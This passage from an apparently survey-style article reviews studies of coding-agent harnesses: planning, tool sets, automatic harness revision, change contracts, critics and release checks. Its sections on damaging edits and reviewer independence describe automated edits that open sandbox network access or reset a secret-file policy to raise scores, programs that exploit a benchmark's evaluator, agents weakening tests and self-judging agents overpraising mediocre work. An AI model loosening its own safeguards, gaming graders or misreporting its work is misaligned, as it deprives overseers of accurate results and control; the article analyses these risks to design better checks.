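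The recall tool made no measurable difference. Elision with recall beat plain elision in 15 of 32 comparisons and lost in 14. In more than half of the settings that offered the tool, no model called it. An agent can often reread a file from disk instead of calling the tool, so these tasks may understate the value of recall for information that exists only in the conversation.

### Planning keeps a weak model going and stops strong ones sooner

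For planning, the harness prompts the model for a plan on the first turn, gives it a tool for updating the plan, and adds the current version to every later request. Fan and colleagues tested planning and tools only with the staged strategy at 128,000 tokens. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks solved, then the cost per task.

| Model | Plan and all tools | No plan | Plan and shell only |
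|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-bench Verified* | | | |
| Nemotron 30B | 25.2 ($0.09) | 13.6 ($0.02) | 10.2 ($0.03) |
| Nemotron 120B | 44.0 ($0.34) | 46.6 ($0.25) | 42.4 ($0.35) |
| Nemotron 550B | 65.8 ($2.33) | 67.8 ($3.31) | 69.4 ($1.11) |
| Mistral 128B | 68.6 ($3.14) | 69.0 ($4.65) | 45.4 ($1.72) |
| *Terminal-Bench 2.1* | | | |
| Nemotron 30B | 13.5 ($0.14) | 9.0 ($0.08) | 3.4 ($0.02) |
| Nemotron 120B | 28.1 ($0.28) | 28.1 ($0.38) | 23.6 ($0.41) |
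| Nemotron 550B | 44.9 ($2.43) | 46.1 ($2.52) | 50.6 ($1.70) |
| Mistral 128B | 37.1 ($2.22) | 39.3 ($3.71) | 43.8 ($2.75) |

The smallest Nemotron model tends to stop early. Without a plan, its median SWE-bench run lasted five turns, and 68.6% of its runs ended before it had edited anything. With a plan, the median rose to 40 turns, and the share of runs that ended without an edit fell to 27.8%. The model's solve rate rose by 11.6 percentage points, and its runs cost more because it did more work.

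The two strongest models, by contrast, repeatedly test a repair after making it. With a plan, the largest Nemotron's median SWE-bench run fell from 108 turns to 74 and Mistral's from 68 to 53, mostly because the models did less checking after the edit. Their costs fell by about 30%.

Fan and colleagues call the lost checks redundant, but some may have caught errors. Both models' solve rates were 0.4 to 2.3 points lower with a plan on both benchmarks, though each difference could be due to chance. The claim that planning helps weak models is based on only one model, and only its SWE-bench result is statistically significant.

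### When a shell is enough

The full set has eight general tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files, fetching web pages, and running shell commands. With only the shell, the largest Nemotron model solved 3.6 percentage points more of the SWE-bench problems than with the full set, at less than half the cost. It combined several operations in one command and made larger edits, so it returned to the same file less often.

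The smallest Nemotron did far worse. Much like Qwen in Goose, it kept calling tools that this harness no longer offered, which it had presumably learned in training. Such calls ended 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench.

With only the shell, Mistral scored 23.2 points lower on SWE-bench but 6.7 points higher on Terminal-Bench. When it had every tool, it already used the shell for 71.9% of its actions on Terminal-Bench, compared with 40.4% on SWE-bench. Without the editing tools, about a third of its SWE-bench runs ended with no edits.

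A shell therefore seems to be enough when the model writes compound commands reliably and the task is mostly command-line work. A model's parameter count is a poor guide to whether a shell is enough, and how often the model picks the shell when it has a choice may be a better one. But the experiment changed more than the list of tools, because removing the editing tools also removed an automatic syntax check after each edit and a rule that the model must read a file before changing it.

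### How software revises a harness

If the best settings depend on the model, developers have to revisit them whenever they switch models. Several research groups have tried to automate that work. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* describes the general scheme, in which one agent works on a task, another diagnoses and scores the result, and a third edits the harness. It reports no experiments, and its basic loop tunes and scores the harness on the same single task.

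A fuller loop could handle the PI runs that hung in a final command as follows. The software collects the trajectories and finds that many end in a command that never returned. It identifies a missing time limit as the cause and proposes a default of ten minutes. It reruns the tasks that hung, and most now finish. It then runs held-out tasks, which played no part in the diagnosis, because the new limit could break some of them, such as a task that needs a 15-minute compilation. The software adopts the edit only if results on the held-out tasks haven't got worse.

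*Self-Harness* (2026) follows this pattern, with small edits that must pass regression tests. It started three models in a minimal harness on three benchmarks. In all nine combinations, pass rates rose on both the tasks used for revision and held-out tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) measures how well models revise harnesses and finds that newer models generally do it better.

### AutoHarness: code that rejects illegal moves

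In a chess competition, 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash came from illegal moves. To prevent these, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had the same model write a program that checks each move before it reaches the game. If the program rejects a move, the harness prompts the model again with a warning.

The model wrote a separate checker for each of 145 text games. The software played each game until the code made an illegal move or crashed, then sent the model up to five failures and prompted it for a better version. It kept many versions in a tree and chose which to refine next, favouring those with more legal moves while still trying others. Every move was legal in fresh test games.

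Ensuring that moves were legal also improved play. Flash with its legality checkers beat the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro in nine of 16 two-player games. In 16 one-player games, its average reward rose from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro. In a further experiment, the generated code chose the moves, with no model call during play. It averaged 0.870 on the one-player games, slightly above the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. However, GPT-5.2 scored higher in five of the games and the code in three.

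Games are an easy case for automatic revision because the environment gives immediate, correct feedback on whether a move is legal. Most of what an agent does in a programming project gets no such feedback.

### Meta-Harness: searching over whole programs

In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) let Claude Code rewrite the entire program around a model. Each candidate harness has a folder with its code, scores and full trajectories, and Claude Code can search all the folders before writing the next candidate. A typical run includes about 60 candidates.

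On text classification, the median candidate scored 50.0% when Claude Code could read the full trajectories, 34.9% when it got scores and summaries, and 34.6% when it got only scores. In one search, two early candidates combined structural repairs with changes to the prompt, and both did worse than before. Claude Code inferred that the prompt changes might have caused the drop and tested the repairs separately.

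The team reports gains in three areas:

- **Text classification.** The selected harness averaged 48.6% on the test sets of three datasets, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, and used less than a quarter as much context. On nine datasets that played no part in the search, it led by 2.9 points.
- **Olympiad mathematics.** The harness retrieved solved problems as examples. On 200 new problems, five models averaged 4.7 points more than with no retrieval, but only 1.3 points more than with a standard keyword search. The paper's abstract calls all five models held-out, though the team used one of them to select the harness.
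- **Terminal-Bench 2.** The harness solved 76.4% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for a strong hand-built harness that served as a starting point. With Claude Haiku 4.5 it solved 37.6%, against 35.5% for the next-best reported agent.

The Terminal-Bench result is the weakest evidence of the three because the search and the final evaluation used the same 89 tasks. Each lead is fewer than two tasks, and the best of many candidates will usually have had some luck. Lee and colleagues justify reusing the tasks on the grounds that the benchmark is small and expensive. They checked for overfitting by reading the code and searching it for text from particular tasks. These checks can find a memorised answer, but not a rule that looks general and happens to suit these tasks.

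### Growing Harness: a gate between training and testing

*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by splitting each benchmark's tasks into three groups. Its system, Growing Harness, starts from a scaffold that has access to the model and the tools but has no strategy, not even a ReAct loop.

The system learns from failures on the 200 training tasks. For each failure, it records which functions ran, and an optimising model may change only those functions or add a few new ones. The model repairs several failures together, which favours general solutions over special cases. The system then tests the changes on the 50 gate tasks. If the success rate falls below that of the last accepted version, the system restores that version and its place in the training sequence. The 50 final tasks serve only to measure the finished harness.

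The gate tasks can't also serve as the final test. Each version was accepted because it did well on them, partly by luck, so the success rate on those tasks overstates performance on new tasks, even if the optimising model never reads the gate tasks' trajectories.

The finished harnesses answered research questions from a fixed document collection (BrowseComp-Plus) and did tasks on websites (WebArena-Verified). The table gives the percentage of final tasks solved.

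| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary tool-calling loop | Growing Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | gpt-oss-120b | 40.0 | 49.3 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | gpt-oss-20b | 40.0 | 39.3 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3.5-4B | 12.0 | 29.3 |
| WebArena-Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 30.0 | 45.3 |
| WebArena-Verified | gpt-oss-20b | 12.7 | 44.7 |
| WebArena-Verified | Qwen3.5-4B | 6.7 | 45.3 |

Most of these figures are uncertain by 10 points or more in either direction because there were only 50 final tasks, but the smaller models' gains on WebArena are far larger. Growing Harness also made 76% to 92% fewer model calls than the ordinary loop. The cost figures exclude the optimising model, so the method reduces total cost only if people reuse the harness often enough.

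Success on WebArena barely depends on the model because the harness's code carries out most of each task and calls the model only about two to five times. The code includes special routines for a shopping site, a forum and a map. The final tasks are new but come from the same three sites, so the result doesn't show that the harness would work on a fourth.

The researchers also removed the gate in a shorter experiment on BrowseComp-Plus. Success on the gate tasks rose to 30% and then fell to 16% as later repairs damaged earlier ones. The version without the gate solved 22% of the final tasks, compared with 36% for the full method. Each version had only one training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a gate should prevent this kind of decline.

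### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

These systems revise a harness specifically to raise a score, while ordinary development has many other aims. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how ordinary development affects the same kind of score. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source programming harness, with the same copy of one Qwen model. They tested each release twice on 50 SWE-bench Verified problems.

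The releases solved 30.5% of problems on average, with no significant upward trend (rank correlation 0.208, p = 0.231). One of the earliest versions had the best result, 39%. Token use rose significantly, from about 391,000 per task on average in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The instructions and tool definitions had grown by 8%, and runs took 18% more turns, each of which resends the history.

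One update raised token use by 52% in a day while the share of solved problems stayed at 26%. It included a rewrite of the search tools and a new format for tool output, and both changes passed all the project's automated checks. The project has more than 300 tests, but none measures how well or how efficiently the agent solves tasks. A repair to the compaction code, by contrast, cut token use by about a quarter.

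The study is better evidence about cost than about success. Ben Sghaier and colleagues treat the changes in success between releases as real because the two runs gave similar overall results. But the runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks. At that rate, chance alone would produce a range of about ten points in the averages of 35 identical releases, and the observed range was 16. The study could also have missed a slow improvement of a few points. Each task had a ten-minute limit, which may have hurt later releases that took more turns.

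The flat result is consistent with the gains from automatic revision. Growing Harness began without a strategy and Self-Harness with a minimal harness, so both had obvious gaps to fill. Qwen Code began as a copy of Gemini CLI, which already worked, and many of its updates added things that SWE-bench doesn't measure, such as support for more interface languages.

### How an edit can do damage

An edit overfits when it helps on the tasks used to develop it but not on others. A crude example is a rule that recognises a benchmark task by name. Growing Harness forbids task identifiers and stored answers in its code, and held-out tasks can expose subtler cases. But held-out tasks from the same benchmark share features that other tasks may lack, so they can miss some overfitting. For example, an edit that makes the agent finish as soon as the visible tests pass might help throughout SWE-bench but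 do harm in a project with poor tests.

An edit can also raise the score by weakening a permission. If many runs fail because the sandbox blocks the network, opening the network would fix them, and a gate that checks only for success would accept the change. It would also accept an edit that resets the secret-file policy from exposed to clean after each upload attempt. Even edits meant to add protection can be flawed. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), one round of automatic edits added a guard on shell commands, and a later round had to close a loophole in it. The safest arrangement is to keep permission rules and graders in files that the revising software can't write to, just as Codex protects its own settings from the agent.

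An edit can break a rare kind of task without anyone noticing. If that kind makes up 1% of real use, a random set of 50 gate tasks has about a 60% chance of containing none of it. An average can also hide damage, because an edit that repairs four tasks and breaks four others leaves the success rate unchanged. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a local change can also cause failures in other modules through its outputs or shared state.

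*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) penalises such damage directly. It scores round r of edits as

s̃_r = s_r − 2ρ_r,

where s_r is the share of tasks solved and ρ_r is the share of previously solved tasks that now fail. Suppose the current harness solves 50 of 100 tasks, and an edit repairs eight others but breaks four. The raw score rises from 0.50 to 0.54. Since ρ_r is 4/50, or 0.08, the penalised score is 0.38 and the edit loses.

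This rule is strict, and random variation between runs would make it reject many harmless edits unless the software ran each task several times. If an unchanged harness lost three of its 50 solved tasks by chance in a rerun and gained three others, its penalised score would also be 0.38.

### Change contracts

Fu and colleagues propose that every edit to a harness carry a "change contract", a record of what the edit should achieve and what it must preserve. They also call for held-out regression tests, safety rules that no edit may break, a trial release to a small share of users, and a way to undo the edit.

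Working systems already use parts of this idea. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, each round of edits includes a file listing the evidence of failure, the suspected cause, the repair, the changed fields, and the tasks that should improve or may get worse. In the next round, the system compares these predictions with the results. It judges all of a round's edits together, so a good edit can hide a bad one. If no version matches the original harness on the development tasks, the system keeps the original.

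*HarnessX* (2026) adds a field for a sign that must appear in the trajectory if the edit took effect. In the time-limit example, the sign could be a message that the harness stopped a command after ten minutes. If more tasks succeed but the message never appears, something else caused the improvement. *Agentic Harness Engineering* reverses an edit automatically when the predicted repairs don't occur, and measures how often its predictions are right.

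Researchers have used contracts and checked the predictions in them, but no one seems to have tested whether writing a contract reduces regressions. That would require running the same revision loop with and without contracts. The closest comparison is the Growing Harness experiment without a gate, but it tests only the rule for accepting edits.

The contract formats in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* and *HarnessX* also lack fields for permissions that an edit may loosen, though they have fields for tasks that may improve or fail. An edit that opened network access would appear only as a changed setting, and all its predictions about tasks could still come true.

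## Experiments on checking an agent's work before it is accepted

Fu and colleagues describe a plan, execute and verify loop for an agent's ordinary work, which resembles a change contract. The plan states what will change and how the harness will check it. For the repair of auth.ts, it might name the one file the agent may edit, require that the three tests stay unchanged, list `npm test` and a type check as the commands to run, and identify the Git commit to restore if the repair fails. The agent then makes the change in a sandbox, where it needs a person's approval for actions with wider effects, such as using credentials or publishing a package. Afterwards, compilers, type checkers, tests, static analysers and reviewers check the result.

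If a check fails, the next step depends on the kind of failure. A compiler error may need only a local correction, a failing test needs a diagnosis, and code that no test covers needs a new test. The loop ends when the required checks pass, when further attempts bring no improvement, or when a person has to decide.

### Computed answers and opinions

*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (Böckeler, 2026) divides checks into computational and inferential ones. A computational check, such as a test, a type checker or a linter (a program that flags suspicious code), takes milliseconds to seconds and gives a repeatable result. An inferential check uses a model to evaluate the work. It costs more and its result can vary from one call to the next, but it can assess things that no test covers, such as whether a repair does what the user meant.

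Many reviewing agents combine computational checks with model judgment. The model picks a command, runs it and interprets the output. The output is computed, but whether the command tested the right thing is still the model's opinion. Fu and colleagues recommend using model reviews to interpret the results of computational checks, not to replace them.

Early research on self-correction supports that advice. In 2023, *Self-Refine* had models criticise and revise their own answers. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reported failures when the model had no outside feedback. But those experiments used much older models, and an agent in a harness can run the program it has written as well as reread its answer.

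### Four places to add a check

Agents don't often use that ability unprompted. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined ordinary Terminal-Bench runs of seven models. Depending on the model, the agent ran a recognised checking command after only 6.2% to 13.6% of editing turns, before the next edit or the end of the run. Including checks made in the same turn as the edit raises the range to 7.3% to 16.5%. Some agents may also have made checks that the count missed.

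The researchers then compared 17 ways of getting more checks, in four layers:

- **Initial instructions** request at the outset that the agent run its finished work, read the real output and fix any defects.
- **Reminders** repeat the request during the work, either after each edit or every few turns, up to four times.
- **Completion gates** act when the agent tries to finish. The harness sends one more message, which asks for another check or rejects the work outright, and accepts the agent's next attempt to stop.
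- **An independent critic** reviews the finished work in a fresh context. It has the task, the agent's changes and access to the live sandbox, where it can run its own tests. If it objects, the agent gets its findings and revises the work once.

The table shows each layer's mean gain in percentage points, with the range across its designs in brackets, and the cost relative to a run without added checks. Without added checks, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified problems.

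| Layer | Designs | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 2 | 2.3 (1.2 to 3.3) | 1.4 (−1.1 to 3.9) | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× |
| Reminders | 3 | 4.2 (3.5 to 5.4) | 2.1 (−0.3 to 3.6) | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× |
| Completion gates | 8 | 3.6 (0.7 to 6.0) | 2.6 (−0.5 to 6.2) | 1.60–1.76× for rejections | 1.48–1.56× for rejections |
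| Independent critic | 4 | 7.7 (5.9 to 9.5) | 5.4 (3.9 to 6.6) | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× |

The critic costs so little partly because it is Qwen3.7-Plus, which has a lower price per token than six of the seven coding models. Reminders cost almost nothing because agents wrote less with them, 14% to 25% less on Terminal-Bench.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues recommend critics and advise against having agents recheck their own work at the end. The evidence for critics is stronger on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench, where rejection gates raised accuracy by 4.1 to 6.2 points, about as much as critics did. These gates send the agent a message that an automated verification pass found the task incomplete, although no such pass was run. Because the message contains no information about the work, much of the critics' benefit on SWE-bench may come from making the agent keep working.

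One model also accounts for much of the critics' average gain on SWE-bench. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 13.8 to 20.7 points from the four critic designs. The other six models gained an average of 1.9 to 4.8 points, less than the 6.7 points they gained from rejections that could come before the agent tried to finish. The critics were still much cheaper than the rejections, and on Terminal-Bench they were also more accurate, whether or not Kimi is included.

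### What the checks caught and what they broke

The recorded runs show why a second reviewer, or critic, can help. One Terminal-Bench task requires a regular expression (a search pattern) that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. Working alone, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that passed all 39 cases in its final test but missed dates that come before the address. In the run with a critic, the reviewer tried such a line, got no match and reported it, and the agent repaired the pattern. In another task, Qwen3.7-Max translated a COBOL program into Python. When the critic tested a payment larger than the account balance, the Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL version leaves out, which made the record one character too long.

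Agents also ran checks that did not cover the requirement they went on to fail. DeepSeek V4-Flash cut a database query from about four minutes to 0.76 seconds and confirmed that the output was identical. It still failed, because the grader allowed only 5% more time than the reference solution's 0.61 seconds.

Checking can also destroy work that was already correct. In one task, the agent sets up a Git server that publishes two branches of a repository as web pages. Qwen3.7-Max, instructed to verify its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the hook that published the pages. It rebuilt both, but the result failed, whereas the same model passed without the instructions. On the same task, after a gate requested another check, Kimi ran tests that left sample text on the published branches, and that run failed too.

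The critics' instructions tell them not to change the deliverable and to put temporary tests in a separate folder. A harness could protect the deliverable better by running tests on a copy of the workspace, or by taking a snapshot before the tests and restoring it afterwards.

### Visual work and repeated reviews

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also tested 18 tasks with visual or interactive results, such as a playable game or a sales chart. Raters from a company data team compared each result with one made without added checks, and didn't know which was which. The score is a net preference, the share of comparisons won minus the share lost.

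| Design | Net preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Initial instructions | −3.2 |
| Reminders after edits | −3.2 |
| Request to recheck, sent early | +2.7 |
| Critic with the agent's changes | +21.2 |
| The same, with compulsory viewing of the result | +23.8 |
| Critic with the full trajectory | +13.2 |
| The same, with compulsory viewing of the result | +21.6 |

These averages make the critics look more helpful than they were for most models. Qwen3.8-Max gained 71 to 92 points from them, while the other six models gained an average of about 4 to 13, depending on the design. Still, the critic that was given only the changes had a positive score with every model, which no design in the other three layers achieved.

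On Terminal-Bench, more reviewing raised average accuracy slightly. One review brought it to 62.7% at $0.47 per run. Four successive rounds reached 66.1% at $0.77, and four critics working separately on the same result reached 65.8% at $0.62. The separate critics cost less because the agent revises only once, in response to all their findings. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%.

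All the coding results come from about 30 selected tasks per benchmark, with three runs of each. The outcome of a single run therefore changes a model's score by more than a point, and many of the differences for individual models come from only a few runs. The averages over seven models are more reliable, but they still depend on the same few tasks. Every experiment also used the same critic model, so the results don't show how much the critic's ability matters, or whether using different models for the critic and the agent helps.

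### A case report from Anthropic

In March 2026 Anthropic described using a separate evaluator in a harness that builds whole applications. Agents that judged their own work tended to praise it confidently even when it was mediocre, especially in design. Using a separate evaluator didn't remove this leniency, but Anthropic's engineer found it much easier to make that evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

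Before each stage, the two agents agreed in writing on what "done" would mean. One stage, a level editor for a game-making program, had 27 criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running program in a browser, as a user would. A stage failed if any of its scores, such as functionality, fell below a fixed threshold.

The evaluator needed a lot of tuning. In early runs it found real faults, then gave reasons to approve the work anyway. The engineer repeatedly read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. Even the tuned version missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. It also couldn't hear, which made it less useful when the agents built a music program.

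This account is consistent with the experiments, which found that a separate reviewer works better than self-review, that the reviewer should operate the finished product, and that visual work benefits from separate review. It can't show how large the benefit is. A single agent built a game maker in which the game didn't respond to input, while the full harness built one that worked, at over 20 times the cost. But the full harness also had a planner, which expanded a one-sentence request into 16 features, so neither the improvement nor the added cost is due to the reviewer alone.

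With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer replaced the review after every stage with reviews of the finished application. The evaluator had become unnecessary for tasks the model already did reliably, but it still caught missing features in harder ones. In the music program, for example, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. When a strong model does routine work, a critic may therefore help less than it did on average across the seven models.

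### How independent a critic is

Giving the reviewer a fresh context removes only some sources of shared error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a separate reviewer may have the same training biases as the agent, read the same misleading documentation or repeat the same assumptions. It therefore recommends that the reviewer start from the acceptance criteria and gather its own evidence by inspecting the changes, running named checks and trying boundary cases.

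Information shown to a reviewer can also bias it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) tested reviewers on programs that pass a benchmark's evaluator without solving the problem. When agents reviewed their own code, such programs became less common with every model, but most models still produced some. Separate reviewers blocked most of these programs, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that the program had passed the evaluator. Passing is normally relevant evidence that a program works, but these programs had exploited the evaluator.

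This may also be a reason to limit what a critic learns about how the agent worked. In experiments by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, critics given the full trajectory cost 29% to 43% more than critics given only the changes. The critics with the full trajectory did better on Terminal-Bench and worse on visual work, with no clear difference on SWE-bench.

*Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 116 tasks in which a reviewing model's size alone didn't predict the quality of its reviews. In the same study, independently checked evidence helped weaker reviewers.

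### Releasing or withholding a result

A critic that returns its findings can improve the work. A check can also just decide whether to release the result, which doesn't change the work but may prevent a wrong result from being accepted. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) measured the effect of such a check separately from that of a plan. The agents handled simulated customer-service requests, such as returns and changes to orders, in the τ²-bench benchmark.

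To test planning, they gave agents either a handwritten plan or a control text of the same length, made by shuffling words from the shop's policy. The control was needed because a longer input could by itself affect the result. Across 265 matched pairs of runs with four models, agents with the real plan succeeded 7.17 percentage points more often (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36). The gain was 13 points on the more complex tasks and 2 on the simpler ones.

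The interval includes zero if either of two models is left out, so the effect may not be general. There is also no record of what the plans' author knew when writing them. If the author had seen the correct solutions, the plans could have revealed part of the answer.

The release check is very simple. After a run ends, the same model reads up to the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and can mark the task as incomplete. It has no tools and can't look at the shop's database. In 229 retail runs, it gave these verdicts:

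| | Correct result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 16 | 83 |
| Not withheld | 76 | 54 |
| Total | 92 | 137 |

The check withheld 61% of the wrong results and 17% of the correct ones. Of the 54 wrong runs it didn't withhold, six were runs in which the agent had never presented the task as finished, which leaves 48 false acceptances. False acceptances fell from 57.2% to 21.0% of all runs, and the check cost less than one cent per run. At least 39% of the results that passed the check were still wrong. In a smaller test with airline bookings, the check again withheld 61% of the wrong results, but also 41% of the correct ones.

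Withholding a result also doesn't undo it. The check runs after the agent has acted, so a wrong refund has already gone out.

To compare the plan with the check, Zhang, Xu and Chen calculate the net value that each adds to a minimal harness:

NV = V·ΔP + L·ΔF − ΔC

Here V is the value of a correct result, L is the loss from a false acceptance, ΔP is the increase in the share of correct results, ΔF is the reduction in the share of false acceptances, and ΔC is the added cost. On tasks that change customer records, the plan was worth $1.97 per run and the check $1.53 when a false acceptance cost $2. When a false acceptance cost $200, the plan was worth $35.13 and the check $97.31. A full harness with planning, repair, memory and the check prevented hardly any more false acceptances than the check alone, at twelve times the added cost.

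This formula flatters the check, because it counts a correct result at full value even if the check withholds it. Suppose instead that a withheld result is worth nothing. Then the retail check loses 16 correct results and prevents 83 false acceptances, so it pays for itself only if

83L > 16V, or L > 0.19V,

ignoring its small running cost. With V at $20 and L at $2, one of the combinations in the study, the check would do more harm than good. In practice, a person might review and release some of the withheld results, which would lower that threshold but add the cost of the person's time.

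### Judging work without outside feedback

In these benchmarks, a hidden grader can establish afterwards whether a check was right. Most real tasks have no such grader, so an agent that makes several attempts has to work out which one is best from the available evidence. *Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this situation. One agent, the Actor, does the task. Another, the Evaluator, uses tools to inspect the resulting files and application data, and reports which requirements the work meets, which it violates and which remain unresolved.

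During a single task, the system improves the instructions for both the Actor, which attempts the task, and the Evaluator, which checks the attempts. In a budget spreadsheet, for example, the first Evaluator looked only for the expected labels and headings, but a revised one read the cells and recalculated the totals. A reviewing model compares the old and new Evaluators' reports on the same attempts. The new Evaluator replaces the old one only if the reviewing model picks its report regardless of which report comes first. The system adopts new instructions for the Actor only if they produce an attempt that beats the alternatives.

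The Actor makes six attempts over three rounds, and the system submits the one it judges best. The table gives pass rates for office workflows (AutomationBench) and banking conversations, and average quality scores for professional documents (GDPval), all as percentages.

| Method | AutomationBench | Banking | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.3 | 35.1 | 70.8 |
| Best of six, chosen by the first Evaluator | 31.2 | 40.5 | 76.8 |
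| Best competing method without outside feedback | 33.7 | 45.4 | 80.1 |
| Verify by Doing | 37.0 | 49.5 | 82.4 |
| The same, without new inspections | 34.3 | 46.0 | 80.5 |
| The same, with a fixed Evaluator | 35.4 | 47.1 | 81.1 |
| A search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6 | 56.4 | 83.6 |

Much of the improvement comes from choosing better among the attempts. When the final Evaluators chose from the same six AutomationBench attempts as the first Evaluator, the pass rate was 4.6 points higher than with the first Evaluator's choices. With the full method, it was 5.8 points higher.

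The benefit of giving the Evaluator tools is less certain. When it could not make new inspections and judged only the existing record of each attempt, scores fell by 1.9 to 3.5 points. This drop is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of about 1.5 to 3 points. But scores fell on all three sets of tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

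The same model filled every role in the main experiments, so the roles could make the same mistakes. In one finance task, the Evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and selected a failing result. The method also needs an environment that it can reset between attempts, so it can't be used directly for irreversible payments or emails. When the method used the benchmark's own scores, results were 1.2 to 6.9 points higher, which gives a rough idea of how much the lack of reliable feedback still lowers performance.

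### A record with each accepted result

If no check is complete, a user needs to know what the checks left out. Fu and colleagues propose that every accepted action carry a bundle of evidence listing the checks run, the assumptions preserved, the regions left untested and the remaining risks. Each check would also state what it can and can't establish. An invented record for auth.ts might look like this:

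| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Checks run | `npm test`: three tests passed; type check: no errors |
| Assumptions | the three tests are unchanged and describe the intended behaviour |
| Untested regions | two other files that call the edited function |
| Remaining risks | users with old sessions may have to log in again |

Such a record would help only if it didn't rely on the agent's own account. The harness can fill in the first row from its own log, and it can compare the test file with the original version, which would reveal whether an agent had weakened the tests. A coverage tool can list the lines of code that no test ran, but it can't detect a requirement that nobody thought to test. DeepSeek's database query ran in full and gave the right output, so a coverage report would not have revealed the problem with its speed.

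The critic used by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues already produces part of this record. It returns a checklist of requirements, each with a verdict, the test it ran and what the test showed. Its instructions require it to mark a requirement as unverified if it can't run the decisive test. A release rule could use these entries, for example by sending a result to a person whenever an important requirement is unverified.

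*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a similar assurance report and proposes updating it after release. An incident in production that contradicts one of the assumptions becomes a new requirement or an open question in the specification. The paper also outlines a study of whether release recommendations based on the report are more accurate than those based on a simple pass or fail. To be worth the effort, the report would have to prevent more false acceptances than a pass or fail does, without causing reviewers to withhold many more correct results.

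## Shared code and shared state among several agents

Agents working on the same project depend on shared state, meaning the files, test results, logs and records they all read and change. A result that passed every check can become wrong when another agent changes code it depends on. The invented record for auth.ts listed two other files that call the edited function. If a second agent is rewriting those files at the same time, neither agent's checks cover the two sets of changes together.

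### Four ways to hold shared state

Fu and colleagues classify multi-agent programming systems by how they hold shared state. The best-known systems they cover date from 2023 and 2024 and ran on much weaker models than today's, so they are now of interest mainly for their designs.

The agents in ChatDev (2023) share only the latest version of the code and have no other record of the project. They imitate a software company, with roles such as programmer and tester, and work through fixed phases of design, coding and testing. Each agent receives the current code in its prompt and passes on a new version.

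MAGIS (2024) gives its agents a shared repository with folders, links between files and a version history. A manager agent creates one developer agent for each file that may need a change, and the system merges their edits. MAGIS also stores a summary of each file and updates it from the Git diff when the file changes.

AgentCoder (2023) shares the results of running the code. One agent writes a program, another writes tests, and an ordinary Python script runs the tests and returns any failures to the first agent.

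In L2MAC (2023), all agents read and write a common set of files stored outside any agent's context. A component called the Control Unit handles every read and write and checks the syntax after each write. It starts each step with a fresh context containing a summary of earlier progress.

Fu and colleagues report that most systems use the first form, sharing only the latest file, although they list seven systems for it and seven for execution results. This design is the easiest to build, because the harness only has to copy the code into the next prompt. It is also sufficient for small tasks, where the whole program fits in the context window and the agents take turns. Problems begin when agents work in parallel or the program outgrows the window. An agent may then have outdated information about the code, and the harness has nothing to check it against. Fu and colleagues attribute the brittleness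 of such systems to this, but their survey compares designs and doesn't measure how often they fail.

### When a team stops

A single agent's loop usually ends when the model replies without calling a tool. In a team, one agent may stop calling tools while others are still working, so the harness needs another stopping rule.

AgentCoder stops when all tests pass, or after five rounds. MAGE, which designs circuits, scores each candidate by the fraction of simulated checks it passes, and stops when a candidate passes them all. CANDOR, which generates tests, has three reviewing agents vote on whether each expected result is correct. Other systems stop when security tools find no more faults, or when the program meets set limits on running time and memory.

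The most common stopping rule in the survey is a fixed number of rounds or stages. ChatDev, for example, can end a phase after ten rounds or when two successive rounds produce identical code. Neither event shows that the code works, since agents that can't find a bug will also stop changing the program.

Stopping when tests pass is better, but only if the tests are good. AgentCoder therefore has a separate agent write them without seeing the code. Suppose the task is to return the median of a list, and the programmer mistakenly returns the mean. If the programmer also writes the tests, it may pick the list 1, 2, 3, whose mean and median are both 2, so the wrong code passes. A test designer who has seen only the task might pick 1, 2, 9, whose median is 2 but whose mean is 4, so the wrong code fails. Like a separate critic, however, an independent test designer can misunderstand the task in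 the same way as the programmer.

### When an agent's picture of the code is out of date

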